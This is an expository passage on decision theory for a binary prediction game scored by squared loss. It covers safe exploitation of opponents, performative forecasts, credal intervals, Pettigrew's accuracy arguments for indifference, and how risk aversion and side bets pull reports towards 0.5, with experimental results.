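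The idea of a cap comes from McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004). They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below what the minimax strategy guarantees. The player chooses the ε-safe strategy that does best against a model of the opponent. McCracken and Bowling were worried about opponents who cannot be modelled. For example, a perfect model of another perfect modeller would need an infinite series of models within models.

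### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues used a different method to reach a similar compromise. A player might have a good model of an old version of a poker program but now face a new version. The player expects the new version to play 75% of hands as before and has no idea about the other 25%, so the player assumes that an enemy controls those hands and looks for a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, of the resulting game. They call the player's strategy at that equilibrium a restricted Nash response.

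In the prediction game, suppose the model predicts that the counterpart chooses A with probability 0.9, and the player's trust in the model is 0.75. The enemy always chooses B against a report above 0.5, so the overall probability of A is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the player reports 0.675. As trust falls, the report moves towards 0.5, which it reaches when trust is 5/9. The report goes no lower, because the enemy would choose A against a report below 0.5, so a player whose trust is below 5/9 reports 0.5 and ignores the model.

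Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any other strategy whose worst case is no worse. The response is optimal against a mixture of the model and an enemy, so no other strategy can do better against the model without doing worse against the enemy. The report of 0.675 has a worst-case loss of about 0.456, so a player who capped the loss at that level would choose the same report. The two methods differ only in whether the player first sets the acceptable loss or the trust in the model.

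In large games the difference matters more, because ε-safe strategies are hard to compute directly, while a restricted Nash response only requires solving a modified game. Johanson and colleagues computed one for each of the seven poker programs and chose the level of trust so that the worst case was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand below the minimax guarantee. These strategies won between 43 and 78 on average, while the best fully tailored strategy averaged 3. However, they won less from weak opponents. The strategy aimed at A60 won 582 from it instead of 2,170.

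### Safe exploitation

Neither method guarantees that the player will do as well as a minimax player. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set that stricter standard for repeated games. Their player may depart from minimax play to exploit an opponent, but must still expect at least the minimax payoff over the whole match. They had once conjectured that this was impossible. They call it a gift when an opponent's mistake gives a minimax player more than the guaranteed payoff. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the player keeps a running total of these gifts and exploits the opponent only when the total covers the most the attempt could lose.

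The loss from reporting 0.5 never varies, so the prediction game has no gifts and their total never rises above zero. A player who wants a guarantee of finishing no worse than someone who always reports 0.5 must therefore report 0.5 in every round, however predictable the counterpart becomes. To profit from a prediction, the player has to accept some chance of finishing worse.

For players who can't compute an exact minimax strategy, as in full-scale poker, Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst case of whatever strategy the player starts with. Under this looser standard, gifts do exist in the prediction game. A player who starts by reporting 0.6 has a worst-case loss of 0.36. If the counterpart chooses A, the player loses only 0.16, which is 0.20 less than the worst case. The player can then risk a loss of up to 0.56 in the next round, which allows a report as high as 0.748. In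 exchange for this freedom, the player accepts a weaker guarantee from the start, an average loss of at most 0.36.

McCracken and Bowling instead give the player a small allowance for extra loss that shrinks over time. In the prediction game, the cap on the extra loss would start at 0.75, which permits any report. After each round, the player adds to the cap 0.25 minus that round's loss, plus an allowance of 0.75 divided by the number of the coming round. The total extra loss can never exceed the sum of the allowances, so the average loss is at most about 0.47 over ten rounds, which is weak protection, and at most about 0.256 over a thousand.

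They tested the method on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an international competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. Fifteen of the programs scored significantly higher with the allowance system added, and four scored lower, though not significantly. The competition's purely random player, which plays the minimax strategy for rock-paper-scissors, came 20th out of 25.

The system in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines these ideas. It uses an opponent's observed frequencies to propose a strategy, then computes that strategy's exact worst case before playing it. In the prediction game this check is trivial because the worst case follows directly from the report.

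### Counterparts who see the report

So far we have assumed that the counterpart chooses without knowing the report. If the counterpart sees it first, the player has to consider how the counterpart would respond to each possible report.

Take a contrarian counterpart, who chooses A with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is

(1 − q)(1 − q)² + q × q² = 0.25 + 3(q − 0.5)²,

so 0.5 is the best report. A report of 0.9 makes the counterpart choose B nine times in ten and has an expected loss of 0.73.

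A conformist counterpart, who chooses A with the reported probability q, has the opposite effect. The expected loss is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 and q = 1. Every report is accurate because the counterpart matches it, but reports of 0 and 1 get the best scores.

The break-even rule still holds if p is the probability after the counterpart has seen the report. A report of 0.5 always loses 0.25, so a higher report beats it exactly when p is above the midpoint between that report and 0.5. Every report above 0.5 meets this condition against the conformist, and none does against the contrarian. A cap on the worst-case loss also still works, because it already allows for the counterpart choosing whichever option gives the player the larger loss.

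A forecast is performative if it influences what it predicts. Scoring-rule theory usually assumes that forecasts have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* treats a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability that holds once the player has made it. The contrarian's only fixed point is 0.5, and every report is a fixed point for the conformist.

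Most counterparts would react less strongly than either. Suppose a report of 0.7 leaves p at 0.7, and any change in the report moves p a quarter as far in the same direction. The honest report is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21. But a report of 0.8 raises p to 0.725 and gives the lowest possible expected loss, 0.205. The player gains a little by exaggerating because it makes the counterpart more predictable. If p moved by more than half as much as the report, the best report would be 0 or 1.

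The same paper proves that the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is limited by how strongly the outcome responds to the report. With two outcomes and a linear response, as in this example, the gap under the Brier loss is at most half the slope. Here the gap is 0.075 and the limit is 0.125. The paper's simulations produced gaps as large as half the slope for slopes up to 0.5.

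The honest report is rarely also the one with the best score. Under the Brier loss, the two coincide if the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the report, or if the honest report is 0.5, where a small change in the report doesn't affect how predictable the counterpart is. This is why 0.5 is both honest and best against the contrarian.

Even if a player makes only honest reports, some can score better than others. In the paper's example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. Publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make the actual probability of a run match it. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about the score prefers 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.6 and is indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, even though depositors are not.

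With only two outcomes and any given limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper scoring rule brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. The paper also shows that such rules must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in his model.

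Alternatively, the player can ignore their own influence when choosing a report. They report the current p, see how it changes, report the new value, and repeat. With the counterpart who moves a quarter as far as the report, a player who starts at 0.5 next reports 0.65, then 0.6875, then about 0.697, approaching the honest report of 0.7. With the contrarian, a player who starts at 0.9 keeps alternating between 0.9 and 0.1.

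## What to report when the counterpart is only partly known

A player often knows something about the counterpart, but not enough to settle on one probability. The player who reported 0.66 believed that 60% of counterparts choose A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.3. Suppose this player instead knows only that the first type makes up between 50% and 70% of counterparts. Then p, the counterpart's probability of choosing A, is between 0.60 and 0.72, and the evidence doesn't favour any value in that range over the others.

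A credal set is the set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. With two possible actions, it is usually an interval from a lowest value a to a highest value b.

More data doesn't always narrow the interval. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) studies economic forecasts in which several versions of a model fit the past equally well but imply different probabilities for the next event. It also covers "structural breaks", where the process changes just as the forecast begins. A player who has watched a counterpart for a thousand rounds has the same problem if the counterpart may have just changed strategy.

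### The worst expected loss

One way to choose a report is to work out the largest expected loss that each report could have, given the interval, and pick the report for which this is smallest. The expected loss can be written as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)² = q² + p(1 − 2q).

For a fixed report q, this is a straight line in p, so its highest point on the interval is at one of the ends. If q is above 0.5, the line slopes down and the worst value of p is a. If q is below 0.5, the line slopes up and the worst value is b. If q is 0.5, the line is flat at 0.25.

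If the whole interval is above 0.5, a report q above 0.5 has a worst expected loss of a(1 − a) + (q − a)², which is smallest at q = a. A report of 0.5 or less has an expected loss of at least 0.25 for every p in the interval, which is more than a(1 − a), so the player reports a. By the same argument, a player whose whole interval is below 0.5 reports b. If the interval contains 0.5, then p might be 0.5, and any other report would then have an expected loss above 0.25, the expected loss of reporting 0.5. The player therefore reports 0.5. In every case the player reports the point of the interval nearest 0.5.

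Christensen and colleagues derive the same answer and show that it also holds for the logarithmic loss. This answer agrees with Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, since the point in the interval nearest 0.5 has the greatest entropy. The restricted Nash response is another example. The player who trusted a model's prediction of 0.9 for 75% of rounds had, in effect, an interval from 0.675 to 0.925, and reported its lower end.

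### The worst regret

The worst expected loss is high partly because some counterparts are hard to predict. Subtracting the unavoidable part, p(1 − p), leaves the regret, (q − p)², which is how much worse the player does than someone who knew p.

The regret is largest at whichever end of the interval is further from the report. Moving the report towards that end reduces the largest regret until the two ends are equally far away, so the best report is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. The largest regret is then the square of half the interval's width.

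| Range of p | What the player minimises | Report | Expected loss at the lower end | Expected loss at the upper end | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Worst expected loss | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Worst regret | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Worst expected loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Worst regret | 0.45 | 0.2225 | 0.2725 | 0.0625 |

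When p is between 0.7 and 0.9, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 loses at most 0.01 and can gain up to 0.03. It is the better report whenever p is above 0.75, which covers three quarters of the interval. When p is between 0.2 and 0.7, reporting 0.45 instead of 0.5 can gain up to 0.0275 and lose up to 0.0225, so the two reports are more evenly matched.

For most players, the midpoint seems the more sensible report when the interval lies well to one side of 0.5. The argument for the other criterion is that players are scored on their losses, not their regrets. If a player must keep expected loss at or below 0.21, it doesn't help that an expert would also have lost heavily.

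A predicting player who considers every value in the interval equally likely also reports the midpoint, because that is the average value of p. An observer who sees only one report can't tell this player from one who has no opinion about where p lies in the interval and wants to limit regret.

Other scoring rules give slightly different answers. Under the logarithmic loss, for an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, the two largest regrets are equal when the player reports about 0.807. The formula that Christensen and colleagues print for this case has a sign reversed and would give 0.193. If the player must name A or B and both mistakes are equally bad, the two criteria lead to the same choice, and the player names A when the midpoint of the interval is above 0.5.

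### Combining experts

Averaging can also be the cautious choice when the range exists because experts disagree. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, compare combining several experts' forecasts with copying one expert chosen at random. They prove that, under the quadratic score, reporting the average forecast maximises the guaranteed improvement over copying.

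Suppose one expert gives A a probability of 0.7, another gives it 0.9, and the player trusts them equally. If the counterpart chooses A, copying one expert at random loses 0.09 or 0.01, an average of 0.05, while reporting 0.8 loses 0.04. If the counterpart chooses B, copying loses 0.49 or 0.81, an average of 0.65, while reporting 0.8 loses 0.64. In both cases, reporting 0.8 reduces the average loss by 0.01.

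Although this guarantee covers the worst outcome, the answer is 0.8 rather than 0.5 because the player measures success against the experts. With more than two experts, the average need not be the midpoint of their range. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The average is 35%, while the midpoint of the range is 40%.

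### When the answer is exactly 0.5

A player who minimises the worst expected loss hedges fully, by reporting 0.5, if and only if the interval contains 0.5. A player who minimises the worst regret reports 0.5 only if the interval is centred on it.

For example, a player who reports 0.5 is hedging in the strict sense if their best guess is 0.6 but they doubt it enough to treat every value from 0.2 to 0.7 as possible. A player who has no opinion beyond that interval is not hedging in this sense.

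Economists call this kind of caution ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person might rather bet on a coin known to be fair than on one with an unknown bias. A report of 0.5 removes the ambiguity, because its expected loss is 0.25 whatever p is. But when p is known to be between 0.7 and 0.9, the ambiguity in a report of 0.7 can only help the player, because the expected loss is 0.21 if p is 0.7 and lower if p is higher.

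With that interval, reporting 0.5 is a mistake for anyone who cares about expected loss, however cautious they are, because every report strictly between 0.5 and 0.9 has a lower expected loss for every p in the interval.

The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. If p is between 0.51 and 0.99, the player reports 0.51 rather than the midpoint, 0.75, and this guarantees a reduction in expected loss of only 0.0001. Excluding 0.5 from the interval therefore makes little practical difference if the interval still comes close to it.

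The player may also be unsure about the interval. Christensen and colleagues suggest averaging the worst expected loss over the intervals that the data support. Suppose the true interval is equally likely to be 0.4 to 0.9 or 0.7 to 0.9. The lower ends average 0.55, so the player reports 0.55, even though one interval contains 0.5. They prove that this kind of averaging can do strictly better than estimating one interval and treating it as correct.

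### The worst case over outcomes

The worst expected loss still averages over what the counterpart might do. A player can instead consider only the worst outcome, as the minimax player did when nothing was known about p. That player reports 0.5 however strong the evidence is, as long as both actions remain possible.

Suppose the player knows only that p is between 0.98 and 0.99. A player who minimises the largest expected loss over that range reports 0.98 and expects to lose at most 0.0196 per round. A player who minimises the largest loss from any single outcome reports 0.5 and loses 0.25 every round, nearly thirteen times as much, to avoid a loss of 0.96 that would occur on average at most once in fifty rounds.

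*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) connects these approaches through a rule with two parameters. The first, α, determines the size of the credal set, which contains every probability that explains the observations at least α times as well as the best-fitting one. The set contains only the best fit at α = 1 and grows to include every probability as α approaches 0.

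Suppose a counterpart with a fixed p has chosen A in eight of ten rounds. The best fit is 0.8, and the set contains every p for which

(p/0.8)⁸ × ((1 − p)/0.2)² ≥ α.

| α | Range of p | Report that minimises the worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 only | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 0.97 | 0.5 |

The same ten observations can therefore justify 0.8, 0.63 or 0.5. With large samples, α = 0.5 corresponds to a confidence level of about 76%, and α = 0.1 to about 97%. The choice of α matters less with more evidence. If the counterpart had chosen A in 80 of 100 rounds, the range at α = 0.1 would be about 0.71 to 0.88, and the player would report 0.71.

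The second parameter, τ, determines how much the player concentrates on bad outcomes. The player averages the losses over only the worst fraction τ of outcomes. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk. It equals the expected loss at τ = 1 and approaches the largest possible loss as τ approaches 0.

Löhr and colleagues apply the average to a whole population of cases, but it is easier to follow in a single round. Suppose that p is at least a, that a is above 0.5, and that the player reports more than 0.5. The bad outcome is then B, whose probability is at most 1 − a. If B is rarer than τ, it takes up a share (1 − a)/τ of the worst outcomes, and the player reports as if that share were B's probability. The report is therefore

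1 − (1 − a)/τ,

or 0.5 if this is lower.

| Range of p | τ = 1 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predicting player is in the top left corner. Moving down the first column adds ambiguity aversion, and moving right along the top row adds risk aversion, a dislike of bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. A player can reach 0.5 through either aversion alone or a moderate amount of both.

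An experiment by Löhr and colleagues shows why a cautious player might need both parameters. A simulated car can take a short route through three hazardous squares or a longer, safe one. The short route is better on average, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. The car has to plan from a fixed set of past observations, which may include only a few from the hazardous squares.

A planner that maximised expected reward always took the short route. A second planner focused on the worst outcomes but used its best estimate of the crash rate, and it also took the short route when it had too few observations. Its estimated crash rate was zero until the data included a crash, so there seemed to be no bad outcome to avoid. A third planner, which focused on the worst outcomes and also used a credal set, never crashed, because a few safe observations could not rule out a substantial crash rate.

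The same problem arises in the prediction game. If the counterpart has chosen A in all five rounds, the best estimate of p is 1, and a player who trusts it reports 1 whatever τ is. At α = 0.1 the credal set runs from 0.63 to 1, so even a player with τ = 1 reports 0.63.

### From a safe report to a rational belief

So far, 0.5 has been something to report. Richard Pettigrew's earlier argument for the principle of indifference makes it something to believe. Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, sets out the argument, which in the prediction game goes as follows:

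1. Accuracy is all that matters in judging a degree of belief. A belief in something true is better the nearer it is to 1, and a belief in something false is better the nearer it is to 0.
2. The right measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, which is the Brier loss.
3. Someone with no evidence should choose the belief with the smallest worst-case inaccuracy.
4. Equal degrees of belief in A and B have the smallest worst-case inaccuracy.

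It follows that someone with no evidence should believe that A and B are equally likely. The fourth step is a mathematical fact, the same one that makes 0.5 the minimax report. Pettigrew defends the second step by listing properties that a measure of inaccuracy should have and proving that only squared distance has them all.

The argument is about the absence of evidence. When the evidence limits the possible chances, Pettigrew uses a different rule, under which a belief is irrational if some other belief has a lower expected inaccuracy under every chance the evidence leaves open. In his example, someone who knows that Hillary Clinton's chance of winning an election is between 70% and 90% shouldn't be 98% confident that she will win. The same rule excludes 50% confidence, since 70% has a lower expected inaccuracy for every chance in that range.

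Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, notes that this rule applies even to people who have no precise degrees of belief. Breaking it makes a person worse off in the long run, with probability 1. But he concedes that he has no answer for a sceptic who doesn't care about the long run. A player who has only one round and wants to avoid a large loss in it might be such a sceptic. If the counterpart chooses B, a report of 0.7 loses 0.49, even though it had the lower expected loss.

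### Which decision rule?

The third premise is the most doubtful. Pettigrew's own example makes the caution behind it look extreme, since someone who considers only the worst case would refuse a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017) objects that Pettigrew offers no argument for the premise and treats this caution as "normative bedrock".

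In *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), Sophie Horowitz examines how much Pettigrew's arguments depend on the decision rule. He uses different rules to defend different requirements on belief, and only his argument for equal degrees of belief relies on the worst case. His argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability needs only dominance, which rules out an option if another is better whatever happens. In the prediction game, dominance doesn't rule out any report from 0 to 1, because any change that lowers the loss if the counterpart takes one action raises the loss if it takes the other.

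A rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives weight to the best case as well as the worst. Call the weight on the best case λ. For a report of 0.5 or more, the player then minimises

λ(1 − q)² + (1 − λ)q².

If λ is 0.5 or less, the best report is 0.5. If λ is higher, λ and 1 − λ are equally good and better than any other report. Someone with λ = 0.7 would therefore report 0.7 or 0.3 even with no evidence favouring either action.

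A less extreme premise than the third would therefore support the same conclusion, since any player who gives the worst case at least as much weight as the best case will choose 0.5. To avoid this conclusion, Pettigrew's critics have to either allow that people may reasonably give the best case more weight or reject this way of choosing beliefs.

Worst-case reasoning also differs from giving every possibility the same probability. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers whether a choice should change when someone splits one possibility into two duplicates, and gives an example with two options. The first is worth 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, and the second is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option is better, averaging 5 to the second's 4. If the second state is split in two and all three states get equal probabilities, the second option is better,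 averaging 5 to the first's 4. The first option has the better worst case either way.

A player might think the counterpart could choose A out of habit, choose A after thinking about it, or choose B. Giving these three possibilities equal probabilities would make the probability of A 2/3. The report with the smallest worst-case loss is still 0.5, because the game scores only whether the counterpart chooses A or B.

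Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, rejects his earlier argument and says that considering only the worst case "demands an excess of caution". In one of his examples, someone must choose between two options while knowing nothing about which of two states is actual. The first option is worth 1 or very slightly more. The second is worth very slightly less than 1 in one state and 1,000 in the other. The worst-case rule requires the first option, but he thinks that choosing the second is at least permissible.

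He now favours a generalised version of Hurwicz's rule, which lets people choose a weight for every case from the best to the worst. Different weights express different attitudes to the risk of being wrong, and he thinks many of them are rational, so someone without evidence may assign a probability of 0.5 but doesn't have to.

### The problem of learning

Pettigrew uses an urn of four balls to illustrate the objection about learning that Wayne Myrvold raised in *Learning is a Risky Business*. The urn holds either one green ball and three purple ones, or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again.

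Two possible urns and four possible sequences of draws make eight cases. If each case has a probability of 1/8, the first draw gives no information about the second. After a green ball, the second ball is green in two of the four remaining cases, so the probability of green is still 1/2, even though a green ball is three times as likely to come from the mostly green urn.

Suppose instead that each urn has a probability of 1/2, and that the probabilities of the draws match the contents of the urns. After a green ball, the probability of the mostly green urn rises to 3/4, and the probability that the next ball is green rises to

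3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

A player who doesn't know whether the counterpart chooses A with probability 1/4 or 3/4 should also report 0.5 in the first round. Unlike the player in the previous case, this player should change the report after the counterpart chooses A.

Pettigrew's newer rule permits the beliefs that allow learning, but only if a person gives the best two of the eight cases at least 9/16 of the total weight. Equal weighting would give them 1/4. If one urn were one-eighth green and the other seven-eighths green, the best two cases would need at least 49/64. People who learn in the ordinary way would therefore have to be optimists, and more optimistic when the evidence is more informative. Myrvold had already observed that mixing the best and worst cases allows some learning, but not the kind one would expect.

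Pettigrew's other reply is to apply the weights to the possible chances instead of the possible outcomes. The person calculates the expected accuracy of a set of beliefs for each urn, then gives more weight to the urn where that accuracy is lower. With these weights, a cautious person gives each urn a probability of 1/2 and learns from the draws. In the prediction game, the corresponding change is to use the worst expected loss over a credal set, which depends on the evidence, instead of the worst loss over outcomes, which doesn't.

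Pettigrew doesn't choose between these versions. He thinks it is reasonable to care about the expected accuracy of one's beliefs and also about their actual accuracy. He therefore accepts that someone who refuses to learn about the urn can be rational. This is a large concession, and critics who consider learning a basic requirement of rationality have little reason to accept it.

### A reason to report or a reason to believe

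Williamson objects that a worst-case argument gives only a practical reason to adopt equal probabilities. This objection applies even if the decision rule is right. It rests on evidentialism, the view that a person's confidence in a claim should match how strongly their evidence supports it. Williamson argues that reading the worst-case argument as a guide to accurate belief contradicts evidentialism. He finds evidentialism plausible enough to prefer the practical reading, and he also prefers that reading of arguments for other rules of rational belief.

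Pettigrew wanted to show that accuracy alone could explain the rules that evidentialists accept, including equal confidence in each possibility when there is no evidence. Williamson objects that this explanation gives the wrong kind of reason, even where both sides agree on the probability.

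## How the payment scheme can make hedging rational

The cautious players discussed so far didn't know where p lay. A player with a definite belief can also have good reason to hedge if the payment scheme gives them a goal other than maximizing their expected score.

### Risk aversion

In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed. The analyst earns 100 × (1 − (q − y)²), where q is the reported probability of success and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the chance of success is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25 under that belief. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way. A risk-averse person values a gamble at less than its average payment, so the analyst may prefer the certain 75.

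Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as the payment grows, so an extra unit of money matters less to someone who already has more. The player then maximises expected utility instead of expected payment. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more risk aversion. From here on, a perfect forecast earns 1 and the worst possible forecast earns 0. Someone with θ = 3.5 is very cautious and would accept a certain 0.19 in place of a coin toss between 0 and 1. The analyst prefers reporting 0.5 to reporting honestly if θ is above about 2.3.

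But neither of those two reports is the analyst's best. Raising q slightly increases the payment if A happens at a rate of 2(1 − q) and reduces the payment if B happens at a rate of 2q. At the best report the two effects balance, once each is weighted by its probability and by the marginal utility u′, the value of a little extra money in that case:

p × 2(1 − q) × u′(payment if A) = (1 − p) × 2q × u′(payment if B).

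Here p stands for the player's belief. At q = 0.5 the two payments are the same, so the marginal utilities cancel and the equation holds only if p = 0.5. A player with any other belief therefore gains by moving at least a little way from 0.5 towards it. With exponential utility, the equation becomes

q/(1 − q) × exp(θ(2q − 1)) = p/(1 − p).

For a belief of 0.75, the right-hand side is 3. A report of 0.6 makes the first factor 1.5, so the exponential must equal 2, which requires θ = ln 2/0.2, or about 3.47.

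| θ | Best report for a belief of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 3.47 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.505 |

An analyst with θ = 3.47 would value the honest report at 71.5, a report of 0.5 at 75, and a report of 0.6 at 77.6.

This result requires a smooth utility function. Suppose instead that the player treats 0.75 as the normal payment and dislikes falling short of it λ times as much as they like exceeding it by the same amount. The player then moves above 0.5 only if p is greater than λ(1 − p). A player with a belief of p = 0.75 therefore reports exactly 0.5 if λ is at least 3.

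Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that risk aversion pulls reports towards 0.5 under every proper rule that pays the same for both outcomes at 0.5, and that more risk-averse players move further. They also show that smaller payments do not always reduce this distortion. With exponential utility they do, because dividing every payment by ten has the same effect as dividing θ by ten. For other utility functions, the effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of gambles over a given proportion of one's payment. Smaller payments make reports more honest if relative risk aversion rises with the payment, make them less honest if it falls, and have no effect if it is constant.

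### Correcting the payments

A scorer who knows θ can change the payments so that the player's utility, rather than the money, follows the Brier score. Liu and Saona prove that a payment s makes honesty optimal for a player with exponential utility exactly when e^(−θs) is a proper loss. The simplest such payment for this game satisfies

e^(−θs) = e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ))(q − y)².

The adjusted payment s is still 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the worst one. The player wants to minimize the expected value of e^(−θs), which is an increasing linear function of the expected Brier loss, so the player does best by reporting their actual belief.

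For a player with θ = 3.47 and a belief of 0.75, the two schemes compare as follows. The "value" is the certain payment the player would accept instead.

| Report | Original payment if A / if B | Value | Corrected payment if A / if B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.45 |

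The correction works by paying much less for the safe report. Reporting 0.5 is still the minimax strategy, but it now guarantees only 0.37.

The scorer has to get θ right, because a risk-neutral player with the same belief would report about 0.99 under the corrected rule. A correction meant to stop hedging would make that player exaggerate severely.

No schedule of fixed payments solves this problem for all players at once. Liu and Saona show that, apart from some freedom in how to treat reports of exactly 0 or 1, only two kinds of rule are proper for every θ. In one, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the action the player rated more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. Extremely risk-averse players consider almost only the lower of a report's two payments, so that payment must be the same for every report. Otherwise, they would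 all choose the report where it is highest. If two reports pay the lower amount for the same outcome, they must also pay the same higher amount, or every player would choose the more generous one. That leaves at most two different pairs of payments, which can show which side of 0.5 a player's belief is on but not how far it is from 0.5.

Such a coarse rule does have the advantage of giving players more reason to form a belief in the first place. Suppose a player starts at 0.5 and can study the counterpart, after which the belief will be either 0.75 or 0.25. For a risk-neutral player paid by the Brier score, studying raises the expected payment by 0.0625. A rule that pays 1 for naming the right action and 0 otherwise raises it by 0.25. Liu and Saona prove that, from a starting belief of 0.5, no rule with payments between 0 and 1 gives a stronger incentive, whatever the player's θ. If studying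 costs 0.1, a player paid by the Brier score will sensibly skip it and report 0.5.

### Bonuses and side bets

A player may also have other income that depends on the counterpart's choice. Suppose the player earns a bonus of 1 if the counterpart chooses A, on top of the payment for the forecast. A report of 0.5 is no longer safe, because the player gets 1.75 if A happens and 0.75 if B happens. A report of 0 fully insures the player, who gets exactly 1 either way, from the bonus if A happens and from the forecast if B happens.

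More generally, a bonus of Δ moves the safe report to (1 − Δ)/2, as long as Δ is no greater than 1. A risk-neutral player ignores the bonus, since no report can change it. A risk-averse player is drawn towards the new safe report. With exponential utility, the equation for the best report becomes

q/(1 − q) × exp(θ(2q − 1 + Δ)) = p/(1 − p).

A player with θ = 3.47, a belief of 0.75 and a bonus of 1 reports 0.29. Anyone who took that report at face value would think the player expected B.

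Economists also call this hedging, in the financial sense, because the report offsets a risk from elsewhere. Such hedging need not move the report closer to 0.5.

If the player can choose the size of a side bet, a report of exactly 0.5 can be optimal even with a smooth utility function. Suppose the player can bet on A at even odds and is considering a report of 0.6. Reporting 0.5 instead lowers the payment by 0.09 if A happens and raises it by 0.11 if B happens. Betting an extra 0.09 on A offsets the loss if A happens and still leaves the player 0.02 better off if B happens. Switching to 0.5 from any other report allows a similar gain without risk, as long as the player can raise or lower the bet enough.

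Armantier and Treich prove in general that if a winning bet returns a profit of k times the stake, a risk-averse player who bets some but not all of the available money reports 1/(1 + k), whatever the player believes. A player with θ = 3.47 and a belief of 0.75 would report 0.5 and bet 0.16 on A. If the player could bet up to 0.5, the report would stay at 0.5 for every belief from 0.5 to about 0.97, so only the size of the bet would show what the player believed.

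### Experiments with linked payments

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso in 2009. The participants made choices equivalent to stating a probability for each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice. The true probabilities ranged from 3% to 90%. The top payment in the basic version was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. In another version, the top payment was ten times as much, slightly more than a month's pay for a newly employed graduate.

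Two numbers summarise each group's reports on the simplest events. The crossing point is the probability at which reports matched the truth. The slope is how much reports rose at the crossing point per unit increase in the true probability. Honest reporting would give a slope of 1.

| Version | Crossing point predicted for risk-averse players | Crossing point observed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
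| Payments ten times larger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Large imaginary payments | no prediction | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | none, all reports too low | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Optional bet that returns twice the stake | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Optional bet that returns four times the stake | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

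Larger payments made people hedge much more, which fits relative risk aversion that rises with the payment. The bonuses and bets moved reports in the predicted direction, but by less than the theory implies. Participants whose payments were hypothetical gave the least biased but noisiest answers.

Risk aversion can't explain all of the hedging. When the researchers used the sum of the two dice to describe events with the same probabilities, which made those probabilities harder to work out, the slope in the basic version fell from 0.74 to about 0.49. A player who maximises expected utility and knows the probability should give the same report however the event is described. So some of the pull towards 0.5 probably came from people being unsure of the probabilities.

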